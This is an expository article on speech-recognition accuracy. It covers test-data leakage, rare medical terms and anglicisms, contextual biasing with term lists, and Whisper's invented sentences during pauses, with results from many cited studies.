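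CHiME-4 contains both real and simulated recordings, and neither set is consistently harder. The clean-speech recogniser behind a denoiser did worse on the real recordings. In *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2024), the baseline recogniser did better on them, with a WER of 12.6% against 15.4% on the simulated set. Tests with artificial noise therefore give a reasonable idea of which conditions will cause trouble, but a maker who wants to promise a particular error rate on the street needs to test on recordings made there.

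### When the test resembles the training data

A test also overstates a recogniser's accuracy if it reuses material from training, including the noise. The lowest error rate of Baranger and Maison's noise-trained word recognisers was 4.8% with noises used in training, 5.5% with different recordings of the same kinds of noise, and 6.1% with noises from elsewhere.

Repeated sentences can have a far larger effect. Agarwal and Zesch (2020), in *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, trained Mozilla's DeepSpeech on German. One of their data sets, TUDA-De, contains 184 hours of audio but only 7 hours of distinct material, partly because five microphones recorded every reading. If developers split such a collection at random, most test sentences also occur in the training data. The WER was 14.9% with a random split and 66.9% when no sentence appeared in both the training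 and test data. Another of their data sets, M-AILABS, had no repeated sentences, and separating the sentences this way made no difference. But it had only about five voices, and when the test used a voice missing from training, the WER rose to 72.1%.

DeepSpeech is long out of date, and current models learn from so much audio that a few repeated sentences would matter less. But developers who collect training data from the whole internet may now pick up public test sets without noticing. Saini and colleagues therefore recorded new speech and keep the test audio private. As a result, they cannot test recognisers that run only on a company's own servers, since they would have to send the company the recordings.

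## Borrowed technical terms and rare names in speech recognition

Even in a quiet room, a speech recogniser can fail on a word that was rare or absent in its training data. In medical dictation, these words are mostly drug names, surnames and borrowed technical terms, and they often carry the most important information.

### How languages change the words they borrow

German usually keeps the English spelling of a borrowed word but changes its pronunciation. *Multitask Learning for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion of Anglicisms in German Speech Recognition* (Pritzen, Gref and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Whistleblower". In German it starts with a "v" sound and ends roughly in "bloh-er", with an English vowel. A program that applied German spelling rules produced something closer to "vistlay-ploer". English rules would also be wrong, because they would start the word with an English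 "w".

Borrowed verbs also take German endings. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) mentions "gedownloadet", a past participle of "download" with a German prefix and ending. Some Germans say "downgeloadet" instead, with the prefix in the middle. Training data may contain "download" thousands of times but neither participle.

Japanese also changes the spelling of borrowed words. *Machine Transliteration* describes how "computer" becomes *konpyuutaa*, written in katakana, the script used mainly for foreign words. Japanese has one sound where English has "l" and "r", so "light" and "right" both become *raito*. *JSUT corpus* (2017), a collection of Japanese recordings, includes *guguru*, "to google", which ends like an ordinary Japanese verb.

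Katakana follows the sound of a word closely, which should help a recogniser, but many loanwords have several katakana spellings. Native words vary too; according to *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition* (2023), *dame* ("not allowed") appears in three scripts. A tester who accepts only one spelling will count correct transcripts as errors. For Korean speech with English loanwords, *HiKE* (2025) therefore accepts both the Korean and the English spelling.

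### Why most words are rare

Le, Jain and colleagues (2021) report in *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition with Trie-Based Deep Biasing and Shallow Fusion* that the 5,000 most common words in LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training audio account for 90% of all the words spoken. The other 209,200 distinct words make up the remaining 10%. At a normal reading speed, 960 hours contain nearly ten million words, so each of these rarer words occurs about five times on average, and many presumably occur only once or twice.

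According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the ten-thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the tenth. Nearly all texts contain "the" and "and", but few outside medicine contain the drug name "rivaroxaban". Enlarging a collection of texts adds more examples of rare words, but it also adds new words that occur only once.

The effect is still large in recent recognisers. Shmyrev's *In-depth evaluation of ASR engines* used a standard test of TED talks to measure errors on words outside the 30,000 most frequent. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and a system from Cohere each substituted a wrong word for about 1.5% of all words, but for 14.7% and 11.9% of the rare ones, respectively. Shmyrev works on a rival recogniser, Vosk, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

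### From pronunciation dictionaries to word pieces

Older recognisers contained a pronunciation dictionary, which listed every word they could write with its sequence of speech sounds. The network identified the sounds, and a search through the dictionary, guided by a separate language model, turned them into words. A word missing from the dictionary could never appear in the transcript, and the recogniser rarely found a word listed with the wrong sounds. Developers usually generated the entries with a program that predicts pronunciation from spelling, and a program trained on German words predicted the wrong sounds for English ones.

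Pritzen and colleagues trained one network to predict a word's pronunciation and, at the same time, to decide whether the word was an anglicism. The two tasks shared the part of the network that processes the spelling, so anything it learned about typically English letter combinations could also improve the pronunciation. The best version minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

total loss = 0.7 · (pronunciation loss) + 0.3 · (classification loss)

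In the first attempt, anglicisms made up only 2.2% of the training words. The network learned to classify every word as German, so it was 98% accurate but detected no anglicisms. Adding about 9,800 anglicisms with pronunciations from Wiktionary solved this problem.

The researchers then generated pronunciations for 18,967 anglicisms and added them to the dictionary of an existing German recogniser. They tested the recogniser on 1.3 hours of newscasts, talks and colloquial videos, in which 1,362 of the 14,028 words were anglicisms. They also tested wav2vec 2.0, which has no pronunciation dictionary.

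| Recogniser | WER on the anglicism test | Anglicisms wrong | WER on ordinary German broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dictionary | 15.80% | 39.50% | 6.56% |
| With entries from an older pronunciation program | 15.76% | 39.35% | 6.56% |
| With entries from the two-task network | 15.65% | 38.33% | 6.57% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 15.69% | 42.07% | 9.34% |

With the two-task network's pronunciations, the recogniser got 16 more of the 1,362 anglicisms right, with almost no harm elsewhere. Some of the pronunciations were still poor, such as "virgin" with a hard "g". But the recogniser got more than 500 anglicisms wrong whichever dictionary it used, so bad pronunciations were probably not the main problem. The language model may have assigned many of these words too low a probability, though the experiment did not test that.

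wav2vec 2.0 belongs to the end-to-end models, which go from sound to text in a single network. Its overall WER was about the same as that of the other systems, but it got the most anglicisms wrong, even though its training had included 557 hours of English audio.

Most end-to-end models output text as word pieces, fragments such as "down", "load" and "et". A few thousand pieces, including single letters, can spell any word, even one that never occurred in training. But developers can no longer correct a single word by editing its dictionary entry. Pritzen and colleagues point out that developers would instead mostly have to train the network further on transcribed speech that contains anglicisms, and such recordings are scarce.

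One alternative kept whole words but computed each word's internal representation from its letters, so developers could add words after training. In *Word-level Speech Recognition with a Letter to Word Encoder* (2019), such a model did better than a word-piece model once its word list grew beyond the 34,000 words it was trained on.

### English terms in current recognisers

Commercial recognisers now handle English terms in German fairly well, at least in a quiet room. Abdoli and colleagues, who work for the data company Perle AI, chose 300 difficult German sentences with English terms and had fluent speakers record them. ElevenLabs' recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 1.8%, Google's 4.1% and Deepgram's 5.0%. German was the easiest of the languages they tested. On Egyptian Arabic mixed with English, ElevenLabs' WER was 13.1% and Google's 59.7%, although part of that difference comes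 from English words that the recogniser wrote in a different script from the reference transcript.

These figures count every word in the sentence, so they do not show how many of the errors were in the English terms. *MUSCAT* (2026), a collection of scientific conversations, scores the English words separately. All the recognisers did worse on these words than on speech in general, though the German part contains only 54 of them.

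*CoSE-E* (2026) compared mixed-language speech with speech in a single language. Mixing significantly raised the error rate in 39 of 62 combinations of model, language pair and comparison language. The count excludes Whisper, which failed in a different way. Without a specified language, it selected one and translated the rest of the speech into English.

### A bonus for expected terms

A hospital can predict many of the terms its doctors will say, such as the names of its patients, the drugs in its pharmacy and the technical terms of each department. In contextual biasing, the recogniser receives a list of these terms with the recording and favours them where they fit the sound. The network doesn't need retraining when the list changes.

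The simplest method, called shallow fusion, changes only the search for the best transcript. A recogniser usually extends several candidate transcripts at once, piece by piece, and keeps the few with the highest scores. The scores are logarithms of probabilities. Andrusenko, Bataev and colleagues (2025), in *TurboBias*, give the standard formula:

W* = argmax_W [ log P(W | X) + λ · log P_C(W) ]

X is the audio, W is a candidate transcript, and P(W | X) is the probability the recogniser assigns to W given X. P_C is the score from the list, and λ is the weight on that score. In the simplest case, the second term adds a fixed bonus for each piece of W that belongs to a listed word or phrase.

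Suppose a doctor says "Follow-up in drei Monaten" (follow-up in three months). With a German accent, "Follow-up" sounds much like "voll ab", two very common German words, because Germans pronounce the "v" in "voll" as "f" and the "b" in "ab" as "p". The hospital puts "Follow-up" on the list, and the recogniser writes it in three pieces, "Follow", "-" and "up". The scores below are invented.

| What the doctor says | Candidate | No bonus | 1 per piece | 2 per piece |
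|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in drei Monaten | Follow-up | −6 | **−3** | **0** |
| | voll ab | **−4** | −4 | −4 |
| Der Verband ist voll ab | Follow-up | −7 | −4 | **−1** |
| | voll ab | **−2** | **−2** | −2 |

Without a bonus, "voll ab" scores 2 points higher than the correct term, "Follow-up", in the first sentence, which makes it e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. A bonus of 1 per piece adds 3 points to "Follow-up", and the program writes the correct text.

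In the second sentence, the doctor says in colloquial German that a dressing has come right off. The text stays correct with a bonus of 1 per piece, but a bonus of 2 adds 6 points, and the program writes that the dressing is "Follow-up", which the doctor didn't say. Any bonus between 2/3 and 5/3 per piece works for these two sentences. With hundreds of terms and thousands of sentences, there may be no single bonus that gets every sentence right.

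The search also has to subtract the bonuses given to words that only begin like a listed term. Andrusenko and colleagues illustrate this with the list "cat", "cats", "csv" and "sit" and the sentence "the cat is sitting", spelled letter by letter. The three letters of "cat" earn 1, 3.3 and 4 points. The first three letters of "sitting" earn the same, but the next letter shows that the word isn't "sit", so the search subtracts all 8.3 points. The bonus grows from letter to letter so that a program that keeps only one candidate at a time follows a listed term to its end.

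The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, tried the method on 13.5 hours of medical recordings with a list of 991 terms. One of their recognisers wrote 38% of the spoken terms correctly without the list and 60% with it. Of the listed terms in its output, 95% were right without the list and 89% with it, so it also wrote more terms that nobody had said. Overall WER fell only from 15.0% to 14.3%. The list left out terms that the basic recogniser already handled well, so the improvement on all medical terms would be smaller.

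### Separate error rates for listed and unlisted words

To measure both effects of a list, Le and colleagues built one for every sentence in LibriSpeech's test sets. It contained the rare words that occur in the sentence, plus 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 distractors, which are rare words chosen at random from the training vocabulary. They then reported three figures:

- overall WER, on all words;
- biased WER, on the words in the list;
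- unbiased WER, on the words not in the list.

When the recogniser inserts a word nobody said, the error counts towards the biased WER if the word is on the list and towards the unbiased WER otherwise.

About 11% of the words in the clean test set were on the lists. Without biasing, the recogniser's WER was 1.7% on unlisted words and 11.6% on listed words, or about 2.8% overall (0.89 × 1.7% + 0.11 × 11.6%). Le and colleagues' full system, which combined a search bonus with changes to the networks, lowered the WER on listed words to 5.7% with 100 distractors and 7.3% with 2,000. On the harder test set, it fell from 26.3% to 14.1% and 18.9% with the same numbers of distractors. The WER on unlisted words hardly changed.

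These lists always contain the right words, which real ones may not. The same team, at Facebook, also tested recordings of people using a voice assistant, with lists of their actual contacts (876 names on average), and the biased WER fell from 48.3% to 11.7%. On videos, where the lists came from titles and descriptions and covered only 1.5% of the spoken words, the biased WER fell from 27.2% to 15.7% and the overall WER from 16.1% to 15.6%.

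In *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering*, Huang and Wang (2025) tested the effect of increasing the bonus, using the harder LibriSpeech recordings and lists with 1,000 distractors.

| Bonus per piece | Overall WER | Biased WER | Unbiased WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | 19.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
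| 7 | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.6% |

A team that chose the bonus by looking only at errors on the listed words would pick 7 and make 17% more errors on all other words than with no bonus. Huang and Wang's own method first uses a small additional network to estimate which listed terms occur in the recording. It kept about three of the roughly 1,000 terms per sentence and used the network's estimates to set the bonus.

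### How overall WER hides a missed drug name

Word error rate (WER) counts all errors equally, so replacing one drug name with another in a 200-word letter adds only half a percentage point. In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) found that medical terms make up only 2.7% of the words in one set of mock consultations, so a recogniser could replace every one of them with a wrong word and still have a WER of 2.7%.

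Behling calculates a separate error rate for a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The scoring treats a multi-word name as one unit, so a recogniser that writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" gets no credit for "insulin". The results for three of the recognisers in the comparison are as follows.

| Recogniser | Sentences with many medical terms: WER | Medical terms only | Mock consultations: WER | Medical terms only |
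|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Whisper base (English) | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

MedASR, a recogniser trained on doctors' dictation, handled medical terms in conversation about as well as the other two recognisers, despite a much higher overall word error rate (WER). Its extra errors were in the ordinary conversation around those terms.

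A fixed list lets laboratories measure errors in the same way, but errors on drugs missing from the list aren't counted. Behling found that the list contained 78.6% of the ingredient names of drugs dispensed in British Columbia. The medical error rate used in *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026) also ignores inserted terms, and the paper warns readers not to use it alone. A recogniser with far too large a bonus could score well on such a measure while inserting terms that nobody said.

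*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), a study of accented medical speech, found that medical terms appeared easier to transcribe than other words. The paper cautions that error rates on medical terms may not reflect how much clinical harm the errors could do.

### Building the list into the network

A search bonus can help a term only if the search has kept it as a candidate. If the network gives the term's first piece almost no probability, the search may drop the term immediately. Several methods therefore pass the list to the network itself.

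*Deep context* (2018) introduced a model called CLAS, which uses attention. A second encoder turns each listed term into a vector, h₁ to h_N, and an extra vector h₀ stands for "none of these". Before it writes the next piece, the network compares its current state with all these vectors and gives each a weight α, so that the weights add up to 1. It then computes

c = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + α_N h_N

and uses c, together with the sound, to choose the piece. When the speaker begins to say "rivaroxaban", most of the weight should go to that term, and during ordinary words it should go to h₀. The network learns this from training sentences, some of which come with lists that contain none of their words.

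In the prefix-tree pointer method of Sun, Zhang and Woodland (2021), in *Tree-constrained Pointer Generator for End-to-end Contextual Speech Recognition*, the list forms a tree in which terms with the same beginning share a branch. *Graph Neural Networks for Contextual ASR with the Tree-Constrained Pointer Generator* (2023) gives an example with "turner", "turin" and "vignette". Once the recogniser has written "tur", the tree allows only two continuations, "n" (for "turner") and "in" (for "turin"). The network distributes probability over these two and also decides how much the tree should count at this point:

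P(piece) = (1 − g) · P_model(piece) + g · P_tree(piece)

Suppose the ordinary model gives "in" a probability of 5%, the tree gives it 90%, and g is 0.5. The combined probability is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 90% = 47.5%. Within an ordinary word, g should be close to zero, so the list has almost no effect.

Studies disagree on whether the list works better in the search or in the network. *Contextualized End-to-End Speech Recognition with Contextual Phrase Prediction Network* (2023) used lists of about 4,000 phrases and reported that a search bonus cut the biased WER by a relative 6.9%, while a trained module cut it by 29.2%. Le and colleagues found that a search bonus worked better than changing their network to use information from a prefix tree. On the harder recordings with 100 distractors, the biased WER was 22.2% with the search bonus, 23.4% with the changed network and 17.7% with both. They had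 trained the network with 400 to 800 distractors, and it lost much of its advantage with 2,000, so developers should train with lists about as long as those they expect in use.

### Term lists in a prompt

Many recent recognisers contain a large language model that processes audio and text together. The hospital can put the list in the prompt, with an instruction to watch for these words. This is convenient, but such models have more trouble with long lists.

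In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) compared three of these models with two versions of Whisper that they had extended to accept a list. At each step, the first version picks the most relevant term on the list, or none. The second adds each listed term to the vocabulary as a single unit, which the network can write in one step. The table gives error rates on names, abbreviations and other special terms in recordings of company earnings calls. In the three middle columns, the list contained the right terms and the stated number of distractors.

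| Recogniser | No list | 0 distractors | 100 distractors | 250 distractors | 250 distractors without the right terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, most relevant term | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper, extended vocabulary | 18.7% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6% | 11.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8% | 13.1% | 17.1% | 18.4% | 26.3% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.6% |

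VibeVoice-ASR was the best of the five when the list in its prompt contained only the right terms. With 250 distractors, both versions of Whisper did much better than VibeVoice-ASR. The difference was larger on YouTube recordings, where VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on the listed words rose from 4.2% to 27.9% as the list grew, while that of Whisper with the extended vocabulary rose from 5.7% to 6.7%.

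Only the last column shows that when the right terms are missing from the list, Whisper does much worse with the extended vocabulary than with no list, mostly because it inserts listed terms that nobody said. A hospital that loads last month's patient list could therefore end up with more wrong names than one that loads nothing. The models with a prompt did not have this problem on the earnings calls.

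Huber and Waibel found that these models did better on words near the beginning of the prompt, and they sorted all the lists alphabetically to keep the comparison fair. They also used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each listed word occurred in the recording, and kept only the words it confirmed. With 250 distractors, this reduced VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on the earnings calls from 16.4% to 12.1%. But it takes one query per word for each recording, and it removed about 6% of the correct terms.

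Gong, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *BR-ASR*, describe a more drastic failure. They trained a recogniser on prompts with 20 to 80 terms. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, its biased WER was 6.4% with 100 distractors but 39.1% with 500, and the overall WER rose to 27.8%. A model trained on longer lists might have done better. The researchers solved the problem by computing a vector for the recording and one for each term, then putting only the 50 terms with the closest vectors in the prompt. With 2,000 distractors, the biased WER was then 7.1%. When they extended the search to 200,000 terms, the biased WER of a related model, which used a separate encoder for the list, rose from 9.9% to 12.8%.

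Even a list of moderate length can reduce accuracy on ordinary words. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026), a list of 100 terms in the prompt lowered the error rate on those terms without improving overall WER, and a list of 500 made overall WER considerably worse. The dictation program should therefore use a short list for each dictated letter, with the patient's name and current medication, rather than the whole drug register.

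A list in any of these forms normally contains only spellings, which may be a poor guide to how people pronounce loanwords and foreign names. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that ordinary biasing still left an error rate of about 83% on such terms. Its method adds the recogniser's wrong transcriptions of a term to the list, so "voll ab" could be listed with "Follow-up" as a known mistake. This worked 22 to 34% better than replacing the wrong text afterwards.

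### When nobody has a list

Some terms, such as the name of a drug released last month, are too new to be on any list. Once developers learn of a term, they can create training examples with synthetic speech. *Using Synthetic Audio to Improve The Recognition of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a text-to-speech program to produce audio for words missing from the training data and trained a recogniser on it. WER on utterances containing these words fell by a relative 57%, and accuracy on the whole test set did not fall. For loanwords, the synthetic voice has to pronounce the term as the doctors do, which is the problem that Pritzen and colleagues worked on.

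For terms that nobody has told the developers about, the best result may be for the program to detect an unknown word and mark where it occurs. Unknown words were clearly defined for recognisers with a fixed vocabulary, and researchers developed several ways to detect them. *Semantic Processing of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words in a Spoken Dialogue System* describes an early system for train timetable enquiries that detected unknown words, assigned them to a category and notified the caller, who could then correct the mistake.

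Unknown words have always been hard to detect. *Improving OOV Detection and Resolution with External Language Models in Acoustic-to-Word ASR* (2019) explains that recognisers that output whole words tend to replace an unknown word with a known one. *Advanced Rich Transcription System for Estonian Speech* (2019) describes a recogniser that transcribed the sounds of an unknown word and then chose the possible spelling whose letter sequences were most common in its vocabulary. The sounds "kris", for example, could stand for "kris", "krys", "Grys" or "Chriz", among others. For a surname in a medical letter, the chosen spelling is little better than a guess, and a reviewer would still have to check it.

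A recogniser that writes word pieces has no fixed vocabulary, so no word is unknown to it. Developers can instead have it mark every word whose probability falls below a threshold. This catches some errors, but misses those with a high probability. In the invented example, if "voll ab" and "Follow-up" are the only candidates, the incorrect "voll ab" has a probability of 88% and would pass a threshold of 80%. The doctor has to spot that error while reading the letter, and the program can then add the corrected term to the list for the next letter.

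## Sentences that Whisper invents during pauses

OpenAI's Whisper copes with noise better than most speech recognisers, but it often writes a sentence during a twenty-second pause in which nobody speaks. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning fluent output that nothing in the audio supports. It differs from ordinary mistakes such as writing "this guy" for "the sky", which come from confusing similar sounds.

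### Careless Whisper

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in conversation. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that usually results from a stroke or another brain injury. It makes speaking difficult, so people who have it often pause for a long time between words. The 437 participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures, and the researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

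The researchers ran every segment through OpenAI's online service twice, in April and early May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, while correct text stayed the same. They therefore looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the person had said, and checked these by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

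The check confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any hallucination that was identical in both runs. Even at this rate, if hallucinations occurred independently, about three quarters of 100-segment recordings would contain at least one.

Whisper produced 312 hallucinated transcripts from the 187 segments over the two runs, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, and invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Another 8% contained website links or phrases typical of video presenters, such as thanks to the viewers. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, the transcript included an invented description of someone who had killed a number of people.

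In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. They attribute the drop to an update that OpenAI released in late November. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments from the full collection and found one new hallucination, but that sample is too small to show that the overall rate had fallen below 1%.

Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison does not measure how often the other services fail on different recordings. Their conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI was therefore too strong.

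### Pauses and aphasia

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses caused the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

The link between voiceless share and hallucinations is weaker within each group. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% voiceless and those without were 40.6% voiceless. In the control group the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a segment changes the odds of a hallucination. The voiceless share had a coefficient of 0.951, so going from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds by e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28.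 Each additional word also raised the odds, with a coefficient of 0.056. People with aphasia said about four fewer words per segment, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.056 × 4) ≈ 0.80. These two effects almost cancel, so the regression attributes most of the difference between the groups to the coefficient for aphasia itself, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The regression therefore supports a link between pauses and hallucinations, but it doesn't establish that pauses explain why people with aphasia fared worse. Other features of their speech may contribute.

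### How silence turns into text

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. Its decoder leaves a window blank only if it gives the end-of-text token the highest probability before it has written anything. Silence contains almost no evidence for any word, so the outcome depends on the training data.

Some of that data was misleading, because the captions of internet videos don't always match the sound. A subtitler's credit may appear over the closing music, or "thanks for watching" may stay on the screen after the presenter has stopped talking. A network trained on enough such examples will learn to associate these phrases with music or silence.

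The words the decoder has already written make related words more likely, which would explain why a sentence about bread and butter continued as a recipe. The decoder may also get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes another more likely.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for where in the network the text loses its connection to the audio. They studied two recognisers with designs different from Whisper's. Bypassing the last stage of the encoder changed the output on nearly every recording, while bypassing a middle stage had little effect. They present this as a precondition for hallucination rather than a full explanation, since nobody bypasses encoder stages in normal use.

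### Tests on audio without speech

Hallucinations are easy to identify in recordings without speech, because any words in the transcript must be invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025) collected 301,317 such recordings, including animals, machines, artificial noise and complete silence. Whisper's large-v3 model produced words for 40.3% of them.

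"Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. The list also contained "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a website where volunteers subtitle videos, which fits the explanation that captions are part of the cause. The particular sound mattered less, since Whisper usually produced different text at each length when the researchers cut or extended the same recordings.

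They then tested the effect of pauses directly. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added sounds without speech before them, after them or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the recordings with 1 second of added sound, 11.9% with 10 seconds, 27.8% with 20 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Silence had a similar effect to other sounds, with hallucinations in 17.1% of recordings against 21.1%, averaged over all lengths. Because the speech was the same throughout, this test is much better evidence about pauses than the comparison of speakers.

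Each layer of Whisper large-v3's decoder contains 20 self-attention heads, which determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off one head position at a time and ran the model on 8,732 clips of city noise. With all the heads working, it wrote text for 99.97% of the clips. Without heads 1, 6 and 11, the rate fell to 24.1%, but WER on clean audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.6%.

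Wang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to these three heads. The heads process the text written so far, which fits the idea that the decoder is following its own text rather than the audio. But switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone, so one cannot assign each head a fixed share of the hallucinations.

The two studies report very different rates for the same model, partly because they count different things. Barański and colleagues ignored outputs without letters or numbers, while Wang and colleagues counted any output at all. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports both figures for large-v3:

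| Audio without speech | Transcript contains words | Transcript contains anything, even a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone (42 clips) | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 100% |

A stray full stop hardly matters in a medical letter, but Zolkepli's rates for words are also well above 40.3%. Part of the difference may arise because Barański and colleagues used OpenAI's own software, which automatically discards some suspicious text.

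### Hallucination in newer recognisers

Researchers have now documented the problem in recognisers other than Whisper. In *HALAS*, a later study of natural speech, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 short recordings from company earnings calls and mark any text that didn't match the sounds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested other systems on files containing only noise.

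| Recogniser | Audio | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | Difficult earnings calls | 43.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Difficult earnings calls | 23.8% |
| Canary-1B | Difficult earnings calls | 33.6% |
| Parakeet | Difficult earnings calls | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise only | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | Noise only | 25.2% |
| FunASR | Noise only | 29.3% |

These figures don't measure how often hallucinations occur in everyday use, because Barański and colleagues deliberately chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed most, and few users transcribe pure noise. The results do show that hallucination isn't confined to OpenAI's models. Models that combine speech recognition with a large language model also hallucinate. According to *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two of them rarely hallucinated on fairly clean speech,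 but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier telephone calls.

The problem doesn't show up in many standard tests because their makers have removed the pauses from the recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 got stuck in a loop or wrote words where a detector found no speech. The rate was 54.7% for unsegmented YouTube audio, but only 0.41% for a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut into stretches of speech.

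### Why WER misses invented sentences

WER gives each word of an invented sentence the same weight as a harmless slip. If the transcript of a 200-word letter contains eight small errors, such as "a" instead of "the", its WER is 4%. The WER is also 4% if the transcript is perfect except for one added eight-word sentence, "The patient has a severe allergy to penicillin."

Koenecke and colleagues point out that readers can often correct an ordinary transcription mistake. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" will probably guess that the speaker said "violins". An invented sentence contains no such clue, and it may be grammatical and fit the topic.

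The effect on a test average is also small. The AphasiaBank segments averaged about 14 words, so if 1.4% of them each gained ten invented words, overall WER would rise by only one percentage point, about the difference between two good recognisers.

In the earnings calls, Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. They tried several measures that compare a transcript with the correct text, and the character error rate was the best at distinguishing transcripts with hallucinations from those without. In randomly chosen pairs with one of each, it was higher for the hallucinated transcript about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it helps somewhat but is far from reliable.

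WER can also stay almost the same while the medical consequences change. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model turn the transcripts into structured notes. With mild background noise, WER rose by only 0.71 points, from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of notes rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. Another language model rated the notes, using facts that doctors had checked. The recogniser inserted fewer words than before, so counting insertions would not have revealed the problem. Lost negations probably caused much of the increase in unsafe notes.

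### Removing pauses before transcription

The most common remedy is a speech detector, also called voice activity detection. It estimates how likely each short stretch of audio is to contain speech, and the program passes only the stretches above a threshold to Whisper. Barański and colleagues compared this with other methods on speech with sounds added before or after it.

| Method | WER |
|---|---|
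| None | 104.8% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping silences, at 20 seconds | 39.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% |
| Removal of repetitions and known hallucinated phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero, then removal of repetitions and phrases | 6.5% |

A good detector helps a great deal, but some errors remain. Whisper had transcribed the original recordings correctly, yet the WER after this processing was 6.5%. The researchers don't say what these errors were. Some may be hallucinations missing from the list, and others may be real words that the detector cut.

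An invented example shows how a detector deletes speech. A doctor dictates "Penicillin allergy", looks at the file for a while and then mutters "none". The detector gives these probabilities:

| Sound | Probability of speech | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Penicillin allergy" | 0.97 | kept | kept |
| Rustling paper | 0.20 | removed | removed |
| Creaking chair | 0.45 | removed | kept |
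| "none", muttered | 0.42 | removed | kept |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program drops the word "none", and the letter states that the patient has a penicillin allergy. With 0.4, the program keeps "none" but also sends the creak of the chair to Whisper, which may transcribe it as "Thank you". No threshold keeps the word and removes the creak, because the creak has the higher score. Speakers with weak voices or unusual pauses are likely to lose more words than others.

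Speech detectors also let noise through. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the recordings in one collection of everyday sounds. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, a study of neuropsychological tests, reports that Whisper sometimes invented speech from background chatter even with a detector, and the researchers corrected the transcripts by hand.

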